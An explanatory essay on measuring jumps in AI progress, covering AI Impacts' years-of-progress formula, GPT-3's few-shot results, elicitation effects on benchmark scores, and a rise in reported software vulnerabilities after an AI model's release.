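# Newly measured language model abilities that have no prior trend to break

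## How a jump is measured in years of past progress

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. The best-known ones answer questions, write code and hold conversations. Developers and outside researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A record score is strictly higher than the score of any earlier release. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, labels a model with such a score "SOTA on release", where SOTA means "state of the art". On a graph of record scores against dates, steady progress looks like a line or a smooth curve, and a jump is a record far above the trend of the earlier ones.

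*Discontinuous progress investigation* (Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Impacts, 2015, last substantially revised April 2020) uses the history of other technologies to help estimate how likely AI progress is to come in a large jump, a question on which researchers disagree. Advanced AI that arrived in one large jump would arguably be more likely to come sooner than forecast, take people by surprise, shift power and be dangerous. Researchers would then do better to study how to prepare, or how to get some warning, than to study when current trends will reach human level. AI Impacts looked at technologies including ships, bridges, telegraphs and explosives, and used the frequency of jumps in them as a starting estimate for AI, which could then be raised or lowered using evidence about AI itself.

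Metres of bridge and tons of ship have no common scale, so the group converted every advance into years.

### The calculation

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as it stood in December 2019. The prior trend is the rate of improvement on a measure before the advance under judgement. A discontinuity is an advance well ahead of what that trend predicted for its date, and its size is the number of years by which it came early. The years-of-progress calculation is:

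discontinuity in years = (new score − last score) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

In the group's example, progress had been 2 units a year, and the last data point, from five years ago, was 600 units. A new development now reaches 800 units. At the earlier rate, this 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took only five, so the jump is a 95-year discontinuity.

Because of the subtraction at the end, the calculation measures how early progress arrives relative to a trend, which is narrower than how suddenly it arrives. Suppose a measure stays flat for a century and then makes up all the progress the trend predicted for that period in one jump. The graph rises sharply, but the discontinuity is zero because the measure has only caught up with its trend line.

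If a measure grows by a steady percentage instead of a steady amount, the same arithmetic works on the logarithms of its scores. Suppose the measure in the example had climbed from 500 to 600 over the fifty years before the last data point. If that growth was linear, it was 2 units a year, and the discontinuity would be 95 years, as before. If it was exponential, it was about 0.37% a year. At that rate, the climb from 600 to 800 would take about 79 years, and the discontinuity would be only 74 years.

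### Choosing the past rate

Estimating the past rate of progress takes judgement, while the scores and dates can be read off a graph. AI Impacts generally reconsidered the rate at each new data point. Its researchers first decided what shape the past trend had. They expected it to be linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and did not usually look for curves that fitted better. They tended to treat a curve that did not bend upward as linear, and leaned toward exponential in doubtful cases.

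The number of jumps found can depend on restricting the expected trend to a line or an exponential. Under that restriction, the largest Royal Navy warships between 1637 and 1876 show eleven discontinuities of ten to a hundred years in one measure of tonnage and six in displacement. AI Impacts also found a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates toward infinity at a finite date, that leaves neither measure with a discontinuity above ten years. A researcher who can pick any curve after seeing the data can often make a jump disappear. This is a fair reason to use only two simple shapes, but it doesn't prove that shipbuilders at the time should have expected either one.

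The group then calculated the slope as the average rate between the last data point before the advance and an earlier one, without fitting a line through the points in between. The earlier point need not be the first on record. If a measure was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then rose steeply, a data point from 1992 might be compared with the rate since 1967. This kind of average depends heavily on its two end points. The group defended it by saying that a researcher had already looked at the stretch of data and judged that a line or an exponential described it.

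When progress speeds up, the faster pace must at some point become the trend against which later advances are measured. AI Impacts generally kept the old trend after one discontinuity and started a new one after two in a row, so the first two advances of a faster period count as jumps and later ones at the same pace do not. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, followed this pattern. One discovery in 1986 came 26 years early and another in 1987 came 140 years early, and around then the yearly gain in the record rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin.

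### Thresholds, and points left unjudged

An advance counted as a "substantial" discontinuity if it was at least ten years ahead of the past trend. Substantial discontinuities of less than a hundred years were "moderate", and those of a hundred or more were "large". Because poor data can make a jump look bigger than it was, a researcher also judged whether each discontinuity was "robust", meaning a clear departure from an established trend. When earlier data points are few or widely scattered, many different lines fit them about equally well, so it isn't very surprising if the next point misses any particular line.

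Some points never reached this stage. AI Impacts usually declined to judge a point in any of these cases:

- Fewer than two earlier points existed, so that there was no prior trend to compare it with.
- The researchers expected that they were missing earlier data, so that even an apparent discontinuity would tell them nothing.
- The value of the measure at that point was too ambiguous.

Points that failed these tests could still help to establish the trend for later ones.

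The two-point requirement exists because it takes two scores to calculate a rate, so the third score on record is the earliest advance that anyone can judge. The rule about missing data is harder to apply because it depends on what the researchers suspect is missing from their records. Cotton gins, the machines that strip seeds from cotton fibre, show why they wanted this rule. Measured in pounds of cotton ginned per person per day, two innovations of 1747 and 1788 look like discontinuities of over a thousand years each, but AI Impacts thought that these could easily come from ignorance of early gins. Eli Whitney's famous gin of 1793 came out at only 10 to 25 years on the same measure.

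An unjudged point gets no figure and does not count as smooth progress. Whether it was a jump remains an open question. The group could sometimes reason around a gap in the data, however. For the *Great Eastern*, an unusually large nineteenth-century steamship, it used a limit from a related trend.

### What the investigation found

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends contained at least one substantial discontinuity, and fifteen contained a large one. In all, there were 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 of them large. They came from 63 events, since one event can show up in several measures. Only 20 of the 88 were robust, and only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both robust and large. One was the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, which put the speed of sending a short message across the ocean 2,085 years ahead of trend.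 Another was nuclear weapons, which put the energy released per weight of explosive roughly 7,000 years ahead.

Of the trends, 32% had at least one large and robust discontinuity. The group looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, partly by offering a bounty for suggestions, so this figure is not the chance that an arbitrary technology will jump. The group describes its figures as a loose upper bound on the frequency of discontinuities in similar trends. It also expected that many minor errors remained in the data.

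Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a discontinuity as large as ten years of past progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* measures progress by the rating of the best program on a Swedish list that ranks chess programs by playing them against one another. This rating rose so regularly from 1984 to 2018 that a four-year discontinuity in 2008 stood out. That discontinuity was partly an artefact, because the list's organisers moved some programs to faster computers at the same time as a stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead.

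The other case is much closer to that of a new benchmark. ImageNet was an annual competition in labelling photographs, first held in 2010. Every team in 2010 and 2011 mislabelled at least 25% of the images. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, mislabelled 16.4%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* used the two earlier competitions, the minimum needed for a trend, and called the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". It put the jump at three years of past progress using the plain error rate, four using its logarithm and six using its reciprocal. AI Impacts preferred the last two because it expected going from 50% wrong to 49% to be easier than halving an error rate of 2%. All three figures are well below ten years, so the verdict is the same for each. But the largest estimate is twice the smallest, and two earlier scores are too few to show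 which is right.

### From centuries to months

Thresholds of ten and a hundred years make sense for the histories that the group mostly studied. Its figures for book production in western Europe, for example, run from the year 600 to 1800 in steps of fifty or a hundred years. Language models have no such long history, and the regular data set of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates a single score for each model from its results on many benchmarks, begins in 2023. Using the index as it stood on 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the highest score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The rate among models without that feature was 6 points a year.

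With the faster rate in the formula, the old threshold becomes unusable. To count as a ten-year discontinuity, a single release would have to beat the previous record by more than 140 points, while the entire gain from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was 36 points.

Jumps on this scale amount to months. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 6 points above the record that o1-mini had set just over three months before. At 6 points a year, that gain is a year of progress, so o1 arrived about nine months early. At 14 points a year, it is about five months of progress, so o1 arrived only two months early. The third-point rule supports the nine-month figure, because o1 was only the second record of the new run and the slower rate would still have applied.

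Epoch AI also publishes a band around each trend line that should contain the next record nine times out of ten, which makes the idea of a robust departure more exact. The band for models without reasoning topped out at about 139 in mid-December 2024. With a score of 142.7, o1 was clearly above it but comfortably inside the band for reasoning models. Both bands use data from after o1's release, so nobody could have drawn them in quite this form on the day.

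The trend itself now needs frequent revision. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, and by Epoch AI's count o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of leader since February 2024 and a median lead of about seven weeks. When Epoch AI compared possible trend lines in April 2026, it scored them on how well they predicted results three to twelve months ahead, with six months as the main test. On three of its four measures, the trend line that fit best jumped once when reasoning models arrived and then rose two to three times as fast as before. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before the change.

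The formula doesn't depend on the ten-year threshold, so a researcher judging AI releases can use six months or a year instead. But it still needs earlier scores to calculate a past rate of progress. When a model gets the first recorded result on a kind of task, as OpenAI's GPT-3 did in 2020 on several tasks it picked up from examples in its prompt, there is no past rate to divide by.

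## GPT-3's learning from examples, and what the calculation makes of it

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion weights, the numbers that are adjusted during training. It was more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2, but had nearly the same design. OpenAI trained it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of web pages and books, then gave it tasks it had not been specially trained to do. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported its scores on more than two dozen existing data sets and on several tasks they had made up.

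### Four ways of setting a task

Suppose someone tests a language model on translating English words into French. In zero-shot testing, the prompt contains only an instruction and the word ("Translate English to French. cheese ="), and the model continues the text. One-shot testing adds one worked example before the question, such as "bread = pain". Few-shot testing adds several, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3, which was as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model could process at once.

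The weights stay the same in all three cases, so the examples have no effect on the next prompt. Fine-tuning, the standard method in 2020, does change the weights. Developers take a model already trained on general text and train it further on examples of one task, usually thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. This produces a separate version of the model for each task.

In-context learning means doing a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. The model may be learning something new from the examples or only recognising a task from its training, and Brown and colleagues deliberately used the term for both.

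### What GPT-2 had already done

OpenAI had tried the same thing on a smaller scale. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) explained why a program that only predicts text might do other tasks. A system built for one task estimates p(output | input), the probability of each possible output given the input, while a system for many tasks has to estimate p(output | input, task). Ordinary writing can express the task, input and output in one sequence of words, as when a news story quotes a French politician and then gives the English translation. A model that gets good enough at predicting such passages should therefore learn to translate, even if nobody has labelled them as translation exercises.

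GPT-2, from February 2019, gave this idea some support with its results on CoQA, a test in which a system reads a passage and answers a series of questions about it. CoQA uses an F1 score, which has a maximum of 100 and gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. GPT-2 scored 55 with no training on the task, which matched or beat three of the four baseline systems that had been trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs. However, people scored 89, and the best fine-tuned system came close to that. Some of GPT-2's success came from simple tricks, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage.

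GPT-2's other results were weaker. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that it had to answer from memory, it got 4.1% right, while systems that could look up the answers got 30 to 50%. Its summaries of news articles barely beat three sentences picked at random. But the summaries got clearly worse when the researchers removed "TL;DR:", online shorthand for a summary, from the end of the prompt, so the wording of a prompt could already get GPT-2 to do a particular task.

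The researchers had put sample questions and answers in the prompt to show what a short answer looked like, so the 4.1% was not strictly a zero-shot score. The closest match among GPT-3's scores is therefore its few-shot 29.9%, which makes the gain from one model to the next about 26 points. Comparing with GPT-3's zero-shot 14.6% instead would make the gain about 10 points.

### GPT-3 beside fine-tuned systems

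The table compares some of GPT-3's few-shot scores with the best earlier results that Brown and colleagues list. Most of those earlier results came from fine-tuned systems.

| Test | What it asks for | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | average over eight language tasks | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| CoQA | answers about a passage, in conversation | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| DROP | answers that need counting or sums | 36.5 | 89.1 |
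| Natural Questions | facts | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| WiC | whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4 | 76.1 |
| TriviaQA | trivia | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| LAMBADA | the last word of a passage | 86.4 | 68.0 |

GPT-3 trails in the first five rows, sometimes by a wide margin. On SuperGLUE it scored slightly higher than a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a 2018 Google model that scored 69.0, but far below the record. On WiC, one of the eight SuperGLUE tasks, GPT-3 did no better than chance. The researchers tried several phrasings of the question, and none worked well. They noticed similar trouble on other tasks that involve comparing two sentences, and suggested that a model that reads only from left to right may be badly suited to such tasks.

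On TriviaQA, by contrast, GPT-3 set a record of 71.2%, working "closed-book", with no text to consult. The best fine-tuned system under the same restriction had scored 60.5%. The 68.0% in the table is from a fine-tuned system that could also search 21 million documents.

Some of these tests had leaked into GPT-3's training text because of a bug in OpenAI's filtering. Retraining would have cost too much, so the researchers rescored the model on the questions that showed no overlap with that text. Most scores hardly changed. The researchers marked two sets of results as doubtful, including those for the Winograd test of ambiguous pronouns, which matters for the calculation below.

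### Learning a task or recognising it

Doing well on CoQA doesn't require much learning from examples. GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. It had most of its lead over GPT-2 without any examples.

The researchers made up some tasks that were unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data. They scrambled 10,000 common words in five ways, and GPT-3 had to recover the original word. One task put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters, so that "succession" became "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". GPT-3 solved 8% of these with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. When the letters were rotated, as in "lyinevitab" for "inevitably", its score rose from 4% with no examples to 38% with a hundred. It almost never recovered a word spelled backwards, however many examples it had.

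These tasks are hard for GPT-3, which reads text in chunks that are often most of a word long and doesn't see individual letters. The steep rise from zero-shot to few-shot is the paper's best evidence that GPT-3 learned something from its prompt. It isn't conclusive, because the training text may have contained similar puzzles, and the examples may only have clarified an unclear instruction.

LAMBADA shows how much this second effect can matter. The task is to supply the last word of a passage, but an ordinary language model is given no sign that the passage must end there, and often predicts a word that would continue the sentence. Brown and colleagues turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank exercises and put solved ones in the prompt. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. With one solved exercise it fell to 72.5%, perhaps because the model needed several to recognise the pattern.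 The same format lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points. GPT-3 could surely already predict the missing words, and the examples showed it what form the answer should take.

Brown and colleagues concluded that whether GPT-3 learns a task from the examples in its prompt or already learned it during training probably varies by task. It must have learned French during training, but it may well have learned to unscramble words from the examples. The difference matters less for measuring progress than it seems, because either way the model does the task from a prompt, and we can score how well.

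### Two records to measure against

AI Impacts generally tracks the best known figure at each date. For GPT-3, that figure could be the best score by any method or the best score by a model not trained on the task.

Most of GPT-3's results did not beat the best previous score by any method. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 scored 71.8, which is 17.2 points below the previous record of 89.0, so there is no gain to convert into years. The same is true of CoQA, DROP, Natural Questions and WiC.

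LAMBADA is an exception, because the calculation works for it. GPT-2 set a record of 63.2% in February 2019, and Microsoft's Turing-NLG raised it to 68.0% a year later, a rate of about 4.8 points a year. GPT-3's few-shot score was 18.4 points higher, which is 3.9 years of progress at that rate. Only about 0.3 years had passed, so the score came about 3.6 years early. GPT-3's zero-shot score came about 1.4 years early. Both figures are well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, though they are large for a field that moves this fast. The closed-book TriviaQA record is harder to judge. Researchers had only recently begun to test models that way, and the earlier scores, 50.1% and 60.5%, came from two versions of the same model and are too close together in time to give a meaningful yearly rate.

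Usually the only earlier score without task training is GPT-2's. The calculation needs two earlier scores, so it can't be done on this basis for CoQA or Natural Questions. OpenAI had only just invented the scrambled-word tasks, so they had no earlier scores of any kind.

A few tests are so close to plain text prediction that researchers had tried language models on them before GPT-2. One is the Winograd test, in which a system must work out what a pronoun refers to. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gives the previous record as 63.7%, which a language model had reached in June 2018, and GPT-2's score as 70.7%, a gain of roughly 10 points a year. GPT-3 scored 88.3% zero-shot in May 2020, about five months ahead of this trend and still a little below the fine-tuned record of 90.1%. The estimate is fragile because the trend rests on about 19 extra questions that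 GPT-2 got right, out of only 273, and because 132 of the questions appeared in GPT-3's training text in another format.

"The best score without task training" may be just a category in which GPT-3 wins rather than a proper measure, since almost anything can set a record if enough conditions are added. AI Impacts tried to avoid obscure measures that could be constructed to contain a jump. Its example was the weekly rate of seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street from one particular shop, around the time her household found out that the shop was the cheapest.

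Two things count in favour of this measure. OpenAI had reported it for GPT-2 more than a year before GPT-3 came out, so nobody chose the category to fit GPT-3's results. It also matters in practice, because collecting thousands of labelled examples for every new task is slow and expensive, and for many tasks nobody has done it. It makes sense to keep both records, as AI Impacts did with separate measures of warship size, and to report both answers. On most tests GPT-3 was not a jump in the best available performance, and nobody can say whether it was a jump in performance without task training.

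### How much depends on the missing years

One might hope that a rough guess at the missing trend would be enough to settle the second question. The CoQA scores show why it isn't. GPT-2's 55 and GPT-3's zero-shot 81.5 are 26.5 points and about 1.28 years apart. Assume, purely for illustration, that the best score without task training had risen in a straight line from zero up to GPT-2's score, and that the rise took T years. The past rate is then 55 ÷ T points a year, and the calculation becomes:

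discontinuity in years = 26.5 ÷ (55 ÷ T) − 1.28 ≈ 0.48 × T − 1.28

Everything now depends on T, which nobody measured. CoQA dates only from 2018, so no record of scores from earlier years exists.

| Assumed start of the rise | Past rate, points a year | Years of progress in GPT-3's gain | GPT-3 against the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 78 | 0.3 | 0.9 years behind |
| June 2016 | 20 | 1.3 | on trend |
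| February 2013 | 9 | 2.9 | 1.6 years ahead |
| Late 1995 | 2.4 | 11.3 | 10 years ahead |

The dates in the first and third rows each have some justification. OpenAI released the first GPT in June 2018, and early 2013 is about when researchers published an influential method for learning word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words. Brown and colleagues begin their short history of general-purpose training on text with such vectors. Moving the start from 2018 to 2013 changes GPT-3 from a disappointment into a modest jump, because each extra year of imagined history adds nearly six months to the result.

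No believable start date, however, gives a ten-year discontinuity. That would require programs with no training on the task to have improved at reading comprehension by a steady 2.4 points a year since about the end of 1995. Radford and colleagues found that even in 2019 language models beat trivial methods on common tasks only once they were large enough, which fits a late, steep rise much better than a slow climb over two decades. Even if GPT-3 had scored 100, the maximum, the rise would have to have begun around 2005 for the jump to reach ten years.

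Another weakness of the straight line is that it treats GPT-2's score as part of the trend. If the rise began in 2018, scores went from nothing to 55 in about eight months, and GPT-2 looks more surprising than GPT-3. AI Impacts' rules would also leave GPT-2 unjudged, because it was the first.

Waiting for more data would not have helped much. The next model to set a record on CoQA without task training would have been the first that anyone could judge against a prior rate, which was about 21 points a year. But after GPT-3 only 18.5 points remained on the scale, so no later model could have shown a jump worth even one year of progress at that rate.

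### Behind the record and still new

GPT-3 could have introduced a new way of doing tasks and still ranked low, because a record measures only how good the best answer was, not what it took to get there. A fine-tuned system's score comes partly from training on many examples of the exact task in the test, whereas GPT-3 used the same weights to answer trivia, translate and unscramble words.

Researchers had fine-tuned BERT-Large on 125,000 examples for SuperGLUE, a set of eight tasks. GPT-3 beat its average score with fewer than eight examples per task, or fewer than 64 in all. The comparison is a little loose because the two models' scores come from different portions of the test, but adjusting for that would not close a gap of about two thousand to one. A graph of the number of labelled examples needed to reach BERT-Large's level would drop sharply in 2020, where the ordinary SuperGLUE graph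 shows no sudden change. But the new graph would have hardly any earlier points, so the calculation would fail there too. The graph would also leave out GPT-3's general training on some 300 billion tokens, far more text than a person sees in a lifetime.

The comparison with the record was also uneven, because the record was set by fine-tuned systems and OpenAI left fine-tuning GPT-3 to future work. GPT-3's rank among those systems therefore doesn't show how good it could have become at any one task. For many things people might ask of a language model, such as comments on a short story, there was no large set of examples and no record from a fine-tuned system to compare it with.

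### Reception, and in-context learning since

Opinion of GPT-3 was mixed in 2020. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay from that year by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, describes "remarkably little interest from researchers" when the paper came out, and mostly dismissive public comment. Attention grew after OpenAI let some people try the model. Branwen believed strongly in larger models and reports the doubters' views second-hand, so the essay is better evidence of Branwen's own surprise than of those views. Branwen had expected the gains from size to be fading by then. Branwen also found it odd that the standard benchmarks had largely missed what seemed to be a leap in kind, and wrote that someone should work out how to measure such flexible abilities.

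By October specialists were more enthusiastic, though still divided. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises a meeting of researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities. The participants found it remarkable that a larger model and more data were enough to produce these abilities. They disagreed about whether GPT-3 understood language, and about whether this mattered if it performed its tasks well. One of them said that the growth of abilities with size "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". That remark and the participants' surprise concern different things. GPT-3's error in predicting text had fallen about as smoothly as expected from earlier models, but few people had foreseen which tasks it would be able to do. Researchers dispute what the smooth fall in error implies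 about jumps in ability.

Stanford's annual AI Index (2021) asked experts for the most impressive AI advance of 2020. They named GPT-3 and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, far more often than any other systems. The report doesn't give the number of experts who answered, and one of its directors, Jack Clark, was also an author of the GPT-3 paper. AlphaFold competed in a contest that had been scoring protein predictions every two years, and the AI Index could plot the best team's results back to 2006. That graph provided a starting point for estimating how many years of progress AlphaFold was worth, but no such graph existed for GPT-3's ability to learn from a prompt.

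People now usually use language models by prompting them, whether they type a request into a chatbot or give it a document to work on. They include worked examples less often than GPT-3's testers did, because developers now train their models to follow plain instructions before releasing them. This training covers so many kinds of task that it is hard to be sure a current model has had no practice at a given one. Most benchmark scores for leading models now also come from prompting, so the two records that were far apart in 2020 have largely merged.

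## An ability nobody tested is not an ability nobody had

The records of other abilities start as abruptly as the record of GPT-3's word unscrambling, but for different reasons. The reason affects what we can infer about older models.

### Three ways to have no earlier trend

Nobody had tested the older systems on the scrambled words, so GPT-2 might have solved some of these puzzles or none. The 2020 results show only that the ability existed by 2020.

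In other cases researchers did test the older models, and all of them scored at the floor, the lowest score a test can show (zero, or the score of random guessing). In a test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed a simulated attack on a computer network in three of ten attempts, while every other model scored zero out of ten, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). These zeros are evidence that the older models were worse under the same conditions, but they don't show how much worse, because a model that fails at the last step gets the same score as one that fails at the first.

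Older models sometimes have valid scores that can't be compared with newer models' scores because the test conditions changed. OpenAI gives its models a set of hacking exercises, but it ran o3 and earlier models in an "original" set-up and GPT-5 and later models in a "refactored" one. The results can be used to rank models within each set-up, and they show that both generations could do some of the exercises, but a difference between o3 and GPT-5 is harder to interpret. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%, so a gap of that size between two generations could come from the set-up alone.

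### One added sentence

Even a proper test can badly understate a model's ability, because the score depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and effort used to get a model to show what it can do. In a well-known example from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They gave it multi-step arithmetic word problems from two existing collections, MultiArith and the harder GSM8K.

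With no examples in the prompt, the model got 17.7% of MultiArith and 10.4% of GSM8K problems right. The researchers then added "Let's think step by step" where the answer would begin, and the model wrote out its working. In a second prompt, they gave it the question and this working and asked for the final number. Accuracy rose to 78.7% on MultiArith and 40.7% on GSM8K.

| What the prompt contained | MultiArith, % right | GSM8K, % right |
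|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight solved examples, answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| The question and the added sentence | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight solved examples with their working | 93.0 | 48.7 |

Other researchers had recently introduced chain-of-thought prompting, the method in the last row. They had reported scores only for prompts that included examples, so nobody knew how well a model could reason through such problems from the question alone.

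The gain came from getting the model to write out its reasoning, since other added words didn't help. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 sentences on MultiArith. "Let's think" scored 57.5%, while "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, slightly worse than adding nothing.

A chart that dated these results by publication would show a jump of 61 points in May 2022, although the model's weights had not changed. Other evidence suggests that the ability was older. In 2021, two other researchers showed that a similar sentence could help with a simple arithmetic problem, but they didn't measure its effect. Kojima and colleagues scored the 2021 sentence at 72.2%. They also reported gains for the larger versions of the original GPT-3 from 2020. An ability therefore existed by the date of its first measurement at the latest, and later tests of older models can only move that date back.

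One could argue that the ability belonged to the model and the prompt together, and so didn't exist until somebody thought of the prompt. That is the right way to date it in a history of what people could do with AI, because a user in 2021 who didn't know the prompt got poor answers. But anyone who wants to know whether training a particular model produced a jump needs to date the ability from the model's release. A chart that dates some abilities by a model's release and others by the discovery of a prompt mixes up progress in training with progress in prompting.

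The result also does not mean that every older model had the ability all along. Kojima and colleagues tested 17 models, with between 0.3 billion and 540 billion weights, and the small ones gained little from the sentence. But failure on a task shows only that the methods tried so far did not work, so even a score near zero can be misleading. When asked to join the last letters of four words, text-davinci-002 got 0.2% right without the sentence and 57.6% with it.

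### How much the test conditions still matter

Reasoning models now work through a problem without being told to, but testers limit how long they can go on, usually by capping the number of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) shows how much this limit can matter. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled human before the model's success rate falls below a set level, here 80% rather than the usual 50%. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, one recent model had a time horizon of about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 4 hours with a limit of 50 million.

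That sixfold difference is about 2.6 doublings. AISI had earlier estimated that the time horizon of leading models on these tasks doubled every 4.7 months, so the larger budget increased one unchanged model's time horizon by as much as about a year of progress would.

The measured rate of past progress also depends on the token budget. Among models released over the previous year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A gain that would take a year at the slower rate would take only seven and a half months at the faster one. However, newer models benefit more from a large budget than older ones do, so a small budget can also hide part of the latest advance. Which effect is larger varies by case.

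More tokens help much more on some benchmarks than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit many answers to each problem. Moving from the usual budget to the largest raised the average score by about 12 points on both FrontierMath, which has very hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many subjects. The average gain was only 0.3 points on HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, and on SWE-Bench Pro, a software test whose usual budget was already large.

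The two large gains warrant some caution. The FrontierMath test used only 12 problems, and in half the attempts the testers told the model whether each answer was right, which a user with a hard question usually can't do. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this help and 8.3 without it. Still, an older model's low score in mathematics under a tight budget is weaker evidence of inability than a low score on HealthBench, where every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

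AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists avoiding underestimates as one reason for careful elicitation. The main difficulty in working out when an ability first appeared is that testers usually take this care with new models. If they give a new model a good prompt, the right tools and 50 million tokens, then compare its score with an old one from a bare question, the difference includes the effect of everything they have learned about testing in between.

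### A score that works on old models

Some measures need no special prompt or task, so researchers can apply them to models that came out before anyone was interested in the ability. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used such a measure for in-context learning. It relies on a model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The better the prediction, the lower the loss. The definition is:

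in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

Both losses are averages over many texts. A model that uses earlier text well predicts the 500th token better than the 50th, so its score is negative. A larger drop in loss means more in-context learning. The positions 50 and 500 were somewhat arbitrary, but Olsson and colleagues found that other positions led to the same conclusions.

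Anyone who can run a model and read its probabilities can compute this score from ordinary text at least 500 tokens long. That includes GPT-2, which came out before in-context learning was a popular research topic. Researchers could therefore use the score to measure models from years for which no few-shot results exist.

The completed record would not help much with GPT-3, however. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, and nearly all of those with more than one layer ended up with a drop of roughly 0.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which means they typically gave the correct 500th token about one and a half times the probability they gave the correct 50th. A two-layer model and a 40-layer model with 13 billion weights scored about the same. The drop also appeared suddenly and early, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, which was 1 or 2% of the way through for the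 large models.

This seems odd, because large models are much better than small ones at learning tasks from a prompt. Part of the explanation is that the score subtracts the loss at the 50th token. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their lead within the first ten tokens, so the subtraction removes that lead from the score. Olsson and colleagues also suggest that the same further drop is harder to achieve from a lower starting loss.

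In-context learning, in the broad sense of using earlier text to predict later text, is common in small models and almost certainly older than GPT-3. Olsson and colleagues found evidence in GPT-2 of the internal circuits that they think are largely responsible for it. But the score for this broad ability cannot show when models became able to unscramble words after reading a hundred examples. Computing it for every model since 2018 would still not give a trend for the abilities that surprised people in 2020.

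### The surge in reported software flaws

There are long records of the vulnerabilities found in software, which are flaws an attacker could exploit, but there is no good measure of the ability to find them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said that the model could find such flaws on its own. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first.

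Reports of new flaws then rose sharply. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* counts 5,923 entries in the main public register for March 2026 and 17,223 for November. Epoch AI also counted about 2,500 serious flaws in July across 21 major software makers and projects, five times the highest monthly figure before the announcement. The year's total passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the figure for 2025 (Hendrix and Faler, 2026, *Bugmageddon?*).

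Since the register goes back years, the calculation gives an answer. The monthly count rose by 1,930 between March 2025 and March 2026. At that rate, the further rise of 11,300 by November would have taken almost six years. It took eight months, so the reports came about five years early, or two years early if the past trend was exponential. But this is a result about reports, and their number depends on more than how good the models are:

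published reports = searching effort × flaws found per unit of effort × share of finds published

Only the middle term measures ability, and it also depends on how many flaws are left to find. The other two terms changed as well.

Spending on searches for flaws rose steeply. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, and OpenAI started a similar programme in May. Epoch AI therefore wrote in June that earlier models might have been able to find the same flaws. If organisations searched five times as much and found flaws at the same rate, they could have produced July's fivefold increase without better models.

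Searching with several models also raises the number of potential flaws found. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports a test in which Echo, a security vendor, had three leading models examine the same three software projects. Together they found 121 distinct potential flaws, of which 100 came from only one model and one came from all three. Each model found about 48 on average. An organisation that went from using one of these models to using all three would therefore find about two and a half times as many potential flaws, without any model improving.

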